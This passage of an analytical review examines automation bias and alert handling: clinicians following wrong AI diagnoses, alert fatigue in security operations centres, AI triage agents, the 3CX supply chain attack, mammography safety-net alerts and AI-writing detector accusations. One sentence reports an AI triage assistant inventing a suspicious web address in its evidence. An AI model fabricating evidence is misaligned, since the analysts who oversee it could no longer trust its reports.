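The table somewhat overstates the harm. The figures without AI cover every slide, including those that the AI got right, and the slides it got wrong may also be unusually hard for people. When Kiani and colleagues compared only the slides that the AI got wrong, its advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. By a rough calculation, that would lower a pathologist's accuracy from 76% to about 45%, or from 92% to about 74%. The harm is still greater on hard cases, but this could be partly because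 the same reduction in odds lowers accuracy by more percentage points when a pathologist is less likely to be right to begin with.

### How 7% and a 60-point gap fit together

Automation bias looks minor in Rosbach's 7% figure and severe in Dratsch's 60-point gap, in large part because the two studies used different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided the overturned answers by all estimates made with the AI, including those where its advice was good. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

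Suppose, as a made-up example, that readers working alone are right 80% of the time, and that wrong advice overturns three quarters of their correct answers. The same behaviour can then produce very different percentages.

| | AI wrong on 30 of 100 images | AI wrong on 10 of 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Of those, images that readers would get right alone | 24 | 8 |
| Correct answers overturned | 18 | 6 |
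| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Overturned answers as a share of all images | 18% | 6% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy is 60 points lower when the AI is wrong than it would have been without the AI, but only 6% of all answers changed from right to wrong.

The tasks and the advice also differed. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose the exact category, so a small shift made the answer wrong, while Rosbach's experts could shift their estimate from 70% to 40% without it counting as an error. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Rosbach's experts could see which cells the AI had counted, which gave them a way to spot its mistakes. Finally, unlike the 7%, the 60 points include the benefit of good advice.

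The useful figure for tamper flags is the share of wrong flags that people follow. If about 91% of a hospital's flags are false, as in the earlier example, a percentage from an experiment where much of the advice was good could greatly understate the danger.

### Good advice that specialists reject

The same experiments also contain plenty of evidence that experts reject correct advice. When the AI suggested the correct category, Dratsch's radiologists still chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was correct.

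In Bellahsen-Harrar's experiment, underuse of the AI seems to have led to more missed cancers than overuse. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified invasive cancer, but the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous change. The AI had high confidence in 12 of these. That is three times the number of cancers that pathologists found alone and then missed with the AI.

Sánchez describes a trial outside radiology and pathology in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. Either way, physicians lose more by ignoring good advice as AI improves.

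Experience doesn't necessarily solve this. Rosbach and colleagues note that the experts who relied on the AI least were better protected from its errors but may also have made less use of its good advice. Training may not be enough either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when an AI's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

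Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that the difficulty is in judging advice, whatever its source, about a question one can't confidently answer.

### From wrong diagnoses to tamper flags

Several of these results suggest that radiologists would defer more to a tamper flag than to an AI diagnosis. Kiani's pathologists followed wrong advice most on the slides they found hardest, and Rosbach's experts relied on the AI more when they had less experience or confidence. A detector was also more useful to the airport screeners in Hügli's experiment when they were worse at the task unaided. Experienced radiologists who can't see a forgery are in the same position as novices, so the experience that helps protect them against a wrong diagnosis may give them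 little protection against a wrong flag.

This is an inference, and some of the evidence points the other way. Rainey's participants could hardly judge the X-rays, yet most kept their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Many participants in Manzey's and von Schenk's experiments ignored verdicts they couldn't check.

A missing tamper flag would probably do less harm than a missing prompt on a mammogram. Taib's readers could find most of the cancers unaided, so they had sensitivity to lose, and missing prompts reduced it. Mirsky's radiologists recognised only two of 30 erased tumours even when they were looking for them, so a missing flag could hardly lower their detection rate. The exception is crude forgeries, which a radiologist might notice without the software but overlook if it doesn't flag them.

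The greatest uncertainty is whether a forged scan would seem difficult to the radiologist reading it. Kiani's hardest slides looked ambiguous, and the pathologists presumably knew they were unsure. A scan with a well-erased tumour looks like an ordinary healthy lung, so the radiologist may be confident that it is healthy and dismiss the flag for that reason. Deference therefore probably depends on whether radiologists understand that they can't see this kind of tampering. Radiologists who understand this may follow nearly every flag, while others may ignore flags they should act on.

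## Alert fatigue in security operations centres

Security analysts deal with alerts similar to tamper flags all day. Most of these alerts concern suspicious network activity, but some are tamper flags in the strict sense, such as those that security tools raised in 2023 about 3CX's phone program after attackers had altered it. The evidence is clear that analysts get far more alerts than they can examine. There is much weaker evidence for the common claim that too many false alerts make analysts stop paying attention, because ignoring an alert that is almost always false can be a sensible decision.

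### From first-line analyst to specialist

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Monitoring tools send it logs and alerts, and a first-line analyst decides which alerts deserve attention, a step called triage.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts handle alerts at a large university's security operations centre, which two of the researchers joined as analysts. For a typical alert, the analyst checks whether an outside address is known to be malicious, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and finds out who owns that machine. The analyst then writes a report and either closes the case or escalates it to someone more experienced. Three analysts there estimated that a routine case took 8 to 20 minutes by hand.

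Specialists work out how an attacker got in, limit the damage, and search for attacks that no tool has flagged. Other analysts review alerts first and escalate some to the specialists, so a true alert can be missed at the first review or left without a response after escalation. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool spotted the malware and a centre in Bangalore escalated the alert, but the centre in Minneapolis took no action.

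Unlike the radiologist with a flagged scan, the analyst can usually check an alert. The problem is that there are so many.

### What set off one centre's alerts

The best measurement comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024), a study of a nine-person centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The researchers looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

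| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but where the activity has a legitimate explanation.

The first row covers only three attacks, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In that attack, in November 2021, the attacker got in through a database account that had no password, then used the machine to scan other computers and guess their passwords.

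An automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for the nine staff. If they had shared these equally and spent 20 seconds on each, they would each have needed to work more than eight hours a day, seven days a week. At ten minutes per alert, the work would have filled about 287 eight-hour shifts every day. The staff can't have examined most of these alerts individually, however attentive they were. The actual number of alerts was higher, because the data covers only network alerts.

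The centre's records contain no clear case of an attack that succeeded because someone overlooked an alert. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the centre detected seven through its monitoring tool. One of these seven produced a single relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The remaining four attacks produced no relevant alerts, and the centre learned of them from users or other sources. However, the list includes only known attacks, and some of the unexplained alerts may have come from attacks that nobody discovered.

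Slow responses are also poor evidence of fatigue. In the November 2021 attack, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the break-in, and an analyst cut off the machine at 7:11. Across two decades of incident reports, staff discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., and more often on Mondays than on any other day, most likely because more people were at work.

### Correct alerts about harmless events

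Before this measurement, most evidence about false alerts came from asking analysts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an interviewee who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

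When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, many of the examples were benign triggers. For instance, a tool may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, but the company needs that version for an old system and has accepted the risk. Other cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also a command for deleting data from a database. Every sale set off an alarm about a database attack because the rule matched exactly the words it was written to detect. It was a poor rule, but the analysts couldn't simply turn it off.

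A more accurate detector won't remove benign triggers, because analysts lack the knowledge of the organisation they need to recognise them. At one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that it came from a newly installed security tool that nobody had told them about. In Yang's data, over 90% of the benign triggers came from three sources: security tests by outside firms, faults in the logging system, and outside websites hosted on the facility's addresses. A few rules could remove most of these, but two of the centre's analysts had to help the researchers work out what they were.

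Tamper detectors will probably have the same problem with files that hospitals change for legitimate reasons. The flags on these files are correct, but a hospital that counts them as false alarms may look for a better detector when it needs to record its own changes more carefully.

The interviews also show why analysts escalate alerts they doubt. Those who work for outside customers feel pressure to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could bring a fine or make them look incompetent. Escalating doubtful alerts is the opposite of ignoring them, but it passes the overload to somebody else. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that tedious checking can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation. They may well be right, but interviews can't measure a decline in attention. The centres were also mostly British and in the security business.

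### An experiment with more and fewer false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect directly. Its 52 volunteers came from university computing mailing lists, an IT security office and two security courses. Playing junior analysts, they escalated or dismissed 50 alarms reporting that a user had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. They had a guide to typical travel times and the level of concern for each city. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check.

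The paper uses "false alarm rate" to mean the percentage of alarms that were false, not the percentage of harmless items that triggered an alarm. The two groups therefore received alarms with positive predictive values of 50% and 14%.

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
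| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision fell mostly because the second group had more false alarms to deal with, 43 instead of 25, and only seven true ones. From the group averages, we can estimate that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%, so the second group was no worse at dismissing them. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms at its own error rates, only about 31% of its escalations would have been true.

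The two groups had similar median detection rates, but the mean was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The paper mentions an earlier study of phishing emails that found worse detection only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

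The clearest effect was that people who mostly saw false alarms took about 40% longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped caring. One participant reported escalating doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". But the session lasted only about an hour, so it provides little evidence about what happens after months of night shifts.

### Right answers without good reasons

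Analysts can often tell which alarms are false, but they may not be able to say why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes an April 2025 study of 12 full-time employees at a security operations centre in German-speaking Europe. They had 30 minutes, their usual tools and a cheat sheet to classify six cases from the centre's own records as true or false alarms and explain each decision.

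They got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. Since four of the six cases were false alarms, someone who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real attacks, they got 19 of 24 decisions right.

Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. A valid explanation had to show some understanding of the cause or be useful to another analyst, so repeating the alert's name didn't count. Every participant recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained why properly. Eleven recognised harmless traffic from software developers, but only one gave a valid reason. Some participants confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal.

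Neither experience nor confidence guaranteed a good explanation. One of the weakest sets of explanations came from someone with over ten years in IT. Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the organisation's equipment. They may have lacked the time or skill to find it.

Poor explanations don't prove poor judgement, because people can recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it, and some may have written too little in the half hour. The correct answer isn't always obvious either. Moosmann and colleagues count one case, involving routine Windows connection checks, as a false alarm, but they say in a footnote that the machine should never have made these checks and call the alarm true.

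Still, deciding by feel has two weaknesses. An attacker's activity will also feel normal to the analyst if it imitates familiar activity. And an analyst who can't explain why an alert is harmless has little with which to counter an AI's fluent argument that it isn't.

### Fatigue or sensible discounting

An analyst who closes every alert of a certain type after a glance may be fatigued, or may be rationally discounting those alerts because they are almost never true.

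The university analysts in Banstola's study seem to have been discounting in this way. They used an AI system that investigated alerts and drafted reports, and they closed as harmless 26 of the 40 cases it marked "uncertain". Fifteen of the 26 were caused by a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The traffic looked suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew students often set up such connections. Nobody independently checked whether they were right in all 15 cases, and the habit would become dangerous if an attacker started using the same service.

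A low hit rate alone doesn't justify ignoring alerts. In Yang's data, about one alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack. By the earlier formula, checking such an alert is worthwhile if missing the attack is more than about 13,000 times as bad as wasting a check. A serious break-in could easily be that much worse than ten wasted minutes. But the centre couldn't have checked every alert, so it had to choose which ones to check.

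A security operations centre could choose which alerts to investigate much better than at random. About a month before the November 2021 break-in, the same attacker scanned the network on five days and raised five alerts. Ignoring these was reasonable because they resembled millions of others. On the day of the attack, however, the compromised machine raised 1,100 alerts within four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine, and ignoring those would have been unreasonable.

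To show that analysts have become less vigilant, we would need to see them handle equally good evidence worse than they used to. For example, they might miss an attack at the end of a shift that they would have caught at the start, skip a quick check that is still worth making, or keep dismissing a type of alert after a colleague has warned them that attackers are now exploiting it.

The kinds of mistakes that increase also help show whether analysts are fatigued. Analysts who become more reluctant to escalate will miss more attacks but waste less time on false alerts, which may be a sensible change of policy. If they miss more attacks and are no better at dismissing false alerts, they have become worse at telling them apart from real attacks, which is much better evidence of fatigue. Analysts can also answer only some alarms without being fatigued, as in probability matching.

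A centre could test this by planting simulated attacks at random times and comparing how analysts handle the same attack early and late in a shift. It would need to compare periods with similar workloads, since an analyst with 200 alerts waiting has less time for each one. None of the studies above ran such a test. The Target case is a standard example of alert fatigue, but it doesn't establish that fatigue was the cause. The staff in Minneapolis may have been worn out, but they may also have judged the alert improbable or been busy with something else.

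Surveys by security vendors can't settle it either. A vendor that sells a remedy for alert fatigue has an interest in finding that it is widespread, and the customers who respond may not be typical. The share of alerts that analysts ignore also doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts deserved attention.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that scores alerts by features such as how rare they are and how many different alerts affect the same machine. Organisations that adopted it have reported anything from an 80% cut in alerts to an 800-fold one. Uetz and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and fewer alerts are no benefit if the true ones disappear too. In their own, more informative test on eight collections of alerts, the best combination of scores had an average AUC of 0.92, where guessing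 gives 0.5, compared with 0.72 for ranking alerts by their official severity. This suggests that analysts could find attacks while reading far fewer false alerts. However, no analysts took part, so the test can't show whether they would be less tired.

### Analysts working with AI triage

AI systems now do some of the triage. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that one agent missed only 14 of 475 real attacks but treated 85 of 319 false alarms as real. If it did equally well on the 13,800 alerts a day in Yang's data, it would still send nearly 3,700 of them to people. This is only a rough estimate because the alerts were of a different kind, but it suggests that even a good agent may leave people with far too much to read.

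The strongest evidence on how analysts respond to AI triage comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or opening malware). One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the queue. A third group got the same order but didn't know about the AI.

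The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so the researchers added two to each analyst's queue by labelling one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless. The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "harmless" verdicts were correct.

| Emails | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent said harmless | 17% | 46% |
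| Harmless, but the agent said malicious | 48% | 54% |

The wrong all-clears misled people. Bono concludes from the second row that analysts don't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking, and notes that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. They may have been careful, but each person saw only one wrong malicious verdict. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

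Deferring to the all-clears may have been reasonable. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared correctly, and analysts with AI got 86% of them right, compared with 65% for those without it. That is about four more correct answers per person, but the chance of missing the one malicious email rose by 29 points. On these figures, deference is the better policy as long as missing a malicious email is less than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. The trial's scoring made it four times as bad. The ratio may be far higher for a company that could lose its whole network to one email.

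Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails that the agent considers harmless without human review. Bono supports this partly because analysts tend to agree with the agent about them anyway. But the analysts caught 54% of its wrong all-clears, and closing the emails automatically would reduce that to zero. If the agent missed one malicious email in five, Bono estimates that analysts using this system would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjusting for experience, the difference was not significant. Analysts using the system would also work much faster. Even in this scenario, with a fifth of the emails malicious, they would still find about three times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI.

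Analysts seem to show a similar pattern in everyday work. Banstola and colleagues examined 108 cases in which six experienced analysts chose to use the AI system. The analysts reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they weren't simply copying. However, the published figures imply that they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. When they changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious, and they raised only two, both from "uncertain" to "malicious".

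This could mean that the analysts had better information about their network than the AI did, or that they were glad to close cases. The researchers didn't have anyone independent redo the work. Of the seven cases that the AI labelled "malicious" and the analyst labelled "harmless", they judged that the AI was clearly wrong in one and that the other six were ambiguous.

The analysts became much more willing to use the Companion once it attached screenshots from the original sources, because they could then check its evidence at a glance. Only three of the 108 cases date from before this change. By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." In one case, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. A screenshot can show that evidence is real, but the analyst still has to judge whether the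 verdict follows from it.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated five risks of using large language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. One manager predicted that people would skip a review because the AI had been working well, then keep skipping it until nobody noticed that the AI was making the decisions. A few interviewees admitted that they already didn't always check the AI's output. Many interviewees wanted the AI to err towards false alarms, so that people could make the final decision. That would protect against missed attacks at first, but it would also bring back the overload that the AI was supposed to relieve.

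### Whether fewer alerts bring more deference

No study here has tested whether people defer more to the alerts that remain after an AI has shortened the queue. Bono's trial comes closest, but everyone in it judged all 25 emails. The researchers calculated the effect of a shorter queue by combining the analysts' answers on the emails the agent flagged as malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

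AI filtering could make analysts more deferential. If the AI removes mostly false alerts, a larger share of the remaining ones will be true, and Manzey's students were more willing to skip a quick check when most alarms were true. But a shorter queue also gives analysts more time for each alert. One of the university analysts said the AI system freed up time to look into cases in more depth.

An experiment to separate these effects would need to vary queue length and the share of true alerts independently. Some analysts might receive 20 alerts an hour and others 100, with half of the alerts true in both groups. Other groups would receive the same numbers with only one alert in 20 true. If analysts with the short queue followed more wrong alerts even when the share of true alerts was the same, the shorter queue itself would be making them less critical.

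If analysts deferred more to the remaining alerts, the harm would be limited in many centres, since a wrongly escalated alert usually takes up some of a colleague's time. The greater danger is in the alerts that the AI closes. A tired analyst with a long queue has some chance of noticing an attack among them, but once the AI has removed them, nobody will look at them unless the centre checks a sample.

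## What happened to real flags: a screening programme, a software attack and university misconduct cases

Records from working institutions can sometimes show how often real flags are right and what becomes of them, which experiments can't. In Germany, radiologists accepted about half of an AI's alerts on mammograms they had just judged normal, which led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. When security products flagged a phone app in 2023, many users and the app's maker dismissed the alerts, which were correct. At an Australian university, staff accused students of cheating on the basis of an AI-writing detector and left them to prove their innocence. Base rates explain only part of the difference between these cases. It probably mattered more whether anyone had a good way to check the flag, and who suffered if it was wrong.

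### Alerts on mammograms that looked normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast screening programme. For each of 260,739 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, at least one radiologist used the AI when reading her mammograms.

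Two radiologists in the programme read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI's "safety net" operates only after a radiologist has marked an examination as normal. If the AI rates that examination as highly suspicious, it shows an alert with the suspicious region marked. The radiologist must then either accept the alert and change the assessment, or reject the alert.

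The AI's score was high enough to trigger the safety net in 3,959 examinations (1.5%). Radiologists saw the alert in only 2,233 of these, presumably because they had already called the others suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of those alerts (48%).

| Stage | Examinations | Share that ended in a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 | 9.1% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 18.9% |
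| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 37.7% |
| Tissue tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 100% |

It therefore took about 11 alerts, or about five accepted ones, to find one cancer. A recall that began with an alert was nearly three times as likely to find cancer as a recall for other reasons, which found it about 13% of the time.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and may have flagged some of them anyway. The overall results suggest the benefit was real. After statistical adjustment, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, without recalling more women. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the difference.

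Doctors could check these flags with a biopsy. Recalled women had further imaging, such as ultrasound, and if a finding still looked suspicious, a doctor took a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. Because the sample comes from the breast, it can reveal a mistake that both the AI and the radiologist made in reading the image. For a scan flagged as tampered with, the closest equivalent is a repeat scan on equipment that the attacker can't reach.

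A biopsy can confirm that a flag was right, but not that it helped the patient. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. Some of the women with this form may have had treatment they didn't need.

The biggest gap in the record is the outcome of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. A rejected alert didn't lead to a biopsy, so we don't know how many of the rejections were correct. If rejected alerts were as likely to be true as accepted ones, they would include about 219 more cancers. The radiologists probably did better than that, because they could look again at the marked region, but their acceptance rate of 48% is also about what random choice would produce. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

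The radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those that the AI labelled neither normal nor suspicious, though they may have spent some of the extra time recording findings.

The AI also labelled 59% of the examinations "normal". Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a group discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. About 1% of recalls therefore found cancer when a radiologist was suspicious of an examination the AI had labelled "normal", compared with 38% when the AI flagged an examination in which a radiologist had seen nothing suspicious. This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because the safety net covers only the 1.5% of cases in which the AI is most confident, while the "normal" label covers more than half. Even so, a radiologist who put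 their own judgement above both kinds of label would have been making a mistake.

The radiologists who saw alerts may also have been unusually receptive to them. They chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations already labelled normal. In von Schenk's experiment on lie detection, people who asked for a verdict followed it far more often than people who got it automatically. Vara, the company that makes the AI, also took part in the screening study.

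Other programmes send the alert to someone else. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI in Hungary that acted as an extra reader and flagged cases for another human review, which also found additional cancers. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares several programmes and concludes that the effect on recalls seems to depend on the AI's threshold and how staff settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

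### A week of true alerts about a phone app

3CX makes internet phone software and has more than 600,000 business customers. In early 2023, attackers linked to North Korea broke into the system that 3CX used to build its desktop app and hid malware in an update. 3CX then signed the infected app and sent it to customers as usual.

The security product SentinelOne began detecting and blocking 3CX's desktop app in large numbers on Wednesday 22 March, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*, describes how customers responded on 3CX's forum. That day, one customer asked whether anyone else was getting the alerts and listed what SentinelOne had found, including code injected into another process's memory. Others had seen the same alerts, but they soon decided that SentinelOne was at fault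 and created exceptions, which are rules that let a program run despite an alert.

More customers reported alerts on Friday 24 March and on the following Monday and Tuesday. ReversingLabs, a software security company, says that firms that manage computers for other businesses also created exceptions, so a single wrong decision could expose many clients.

On Tuesday 28 March, a customer who had created an exception wrote that they didn't like "defaulting to trust" when such attacks were common. A few minutes later, 3CX's support team joined the discussion for the first time and told customers to contact SentinelOne. Another customer replied that 3CX should do this itself, since so many people had the same problem. The representative answered that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and "it's not exactly our place to comment on it".

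The next day, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was contacting servers that attackers controlled. CrowdStrike had also seen the attackers send further malware to some machines and, in a few cases, operate them manually. SentinelOne published its own findings that evening. 3CX warned its customers on Thursday 30 March, and its chief executive, Nick Galea, told them to uninstall the app.

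Galea later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a digest of a report in The Register, quotes him as saying that 3CX checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal gave the all-clear, so 3CX concluded the alert was false. It checked again a few days later and got the same result.

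This doesn't fit easily with what Galea wrote at the time. According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, Galea told the forum that the issue was reported to 3CX on the evening of 29 March, the day after its support staff had discussed the alerts. He may have meant the attack that CrowdStrike had confirmed, not the earlier alerts. The public record doesn't show when 3CX ran the VirusTotal checks or who ran them.

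### Why the all-clear was misleading

VirusTotal's engines don't always behave like the products companies install, so it may be a weaker second opinion than the number of engines suggests. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) points out that VirusTotal runs command-line versions, not the desktop versions most people use. VirusTotal warns that its engines may not behave in the same way as the commercial products, and says antivirus companies often make them more sensitive. *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* adds that the reliability of these engines compared with their desktop counterparts isn't well understood.

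SentinelOne raised the alarm over what the app did while running, whereas 3CX's second check scanned a file. Huntress (2023), another security company, found that the malicious code was in two supporting files, and that the main contents of one were encrypted. If 3CX uploaded only the main program, the scan may not have covered these files.

A clean scan is weak evidence against tampering when the malware is new. Suppose, with made-up figures, that VirusTotal clears 95% of genuine apps and 80% of apps that contain previously unseen malware. An all-clear multiplies the odds of tampering by 80/95, or 0.84. If the chance of tampering was 50% before the scan, it is still 46% after it. Repeating the scan a few days later adds almost nothing unless vendors have updated their engines since the first scan.

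The app also looked safe because it had a valid signature from 3CX. CERT NZ's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023) confirms that the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so an administrator who installed the update on a test machine and watched its network traffic for an afternoon would have seen nothing wrong.

The number of complaints also proved little at first, because they came from users of the same security product. In the mailing-list thread *Critical 3CX Windows/Mac hack*, a network operator asked on 30 March whether anybody had personally seen another product detect the app. A colleague listed several, but noted that one of these, ESET, might have copied SentinelOne's result. In the same thread, DaZZa (2023) called the users' readiness to create exceptions "utterly terrifying".

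Better checks existed, but most customers couldn't carry them out. ReversingLabs, which sells tools for this purpose, found that two standard libraries in the app differed from the normal versions and considers this ample evidence of tampering. 3CX could have made the same comparison. It could also have asked SentinelOne what had triggered the alert, as its customer suggested, though SentinelOne might have needed time to answer. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* says the company's researchers needed almost a day to work out why their own AI had blocked the app. The company was advertising its product, but the admission is unflattering and therefore more believable. If specialists with full access to the detector needed a day, a small business had little hope of checking the flag itself.

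3CX had already received many verdicts on the app, but it changed its mind only when CrowdStrike explained what the app was doing, giving it "full details", in Galea's words.

### Whether it was foolish to dismiss the alerts

Dismissing the alerts was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Galea says false alarms are common for this kind of app. Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, notes that Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged many links to the video-call service Zoom in the same week. Very few updates from established companies contain malware, so customers had good reason to think the alert was probably false.

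The customer could have left the app blocked until SentinelOne replied, rather than creating an exception. An exception goes further than ignoring an alert, because it also stops the security product from blocking the app in future. Leaving the app blocked would have caused disruption, and even after the attack was public, Huntress chose not to cut off infected computers automatically, for fear of taking phone systems offline. But 3CX had a web version that, by 3CX's own estimate, did 95% of what the desktop app did, and many customers could probably have used that for a few days.

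The harm was very uneven. Huntress alone sent 2,783 incident reports about infected copies of the app, but according to 3CX, the attackers chose their targets and the malware lay dormant on the vast majority of systems. ReversingLabs reports that cryptocurrency companies seem to have been the main targets. Most customers who created an exception may therefore have suffered no harm, and some may have concluded that their decision wasn't so bad.

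3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to pass alerts on to the company whose product raised them, as the customer had asked. But in one thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff classified an alert as false because they had no similar reports and had heard nothing more from the customer, although a customer's silence is poor evidence that an app is safe.

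### Students accused of using AI

Australian Catholic University (ACU) used a Turnitin detector that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported for the broadcaster ABC that ACU recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024. About 90% related to AI, according to internal documents. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

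Broadley said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone. A paramedicine student whose essay the detector had rated 84% AI-written asked for further evidence. The university sent back the same essay without the highlighting.

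In practice, the students had to prove that they hadn't cheated. Staff asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which Broadley says no longer happens. The paramedic student handed over dozens of pages. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this contributed to her not getting a graduate job.

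Investigators can reasonably ask for drafts, which provide evidence the detector doesn't have. But a student who wrote an essay honestly may not have kept any, so a lack of drafts is weak evidence of guilt. An investigator who treats it as confirmation makes much the same mistake 3CX made with VirusTotal, relying on a check that would often give the same result whether or not the flag was true.

We can't infer the detector's error rate from the share of dismissed cases. Some referrals may not have come from the detector, investigators may have dismissed cases against guilty students for lack of proof, and innocent students may have failed to clear themselves. The published figures also don't fit together well. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, at most 10% concerned anything else. Broadley says AI accounted for only about half of confirmed breaches, so confirmed breaches of all kinds should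 make up no more than about 20% of referrals. Adding the quarter that ACU dismissed still leaves more than half unaccounted for. Many may have been unresolved, staff may have confirmed a different offence from the one they first suspected, or the 90% figure may be wrong.

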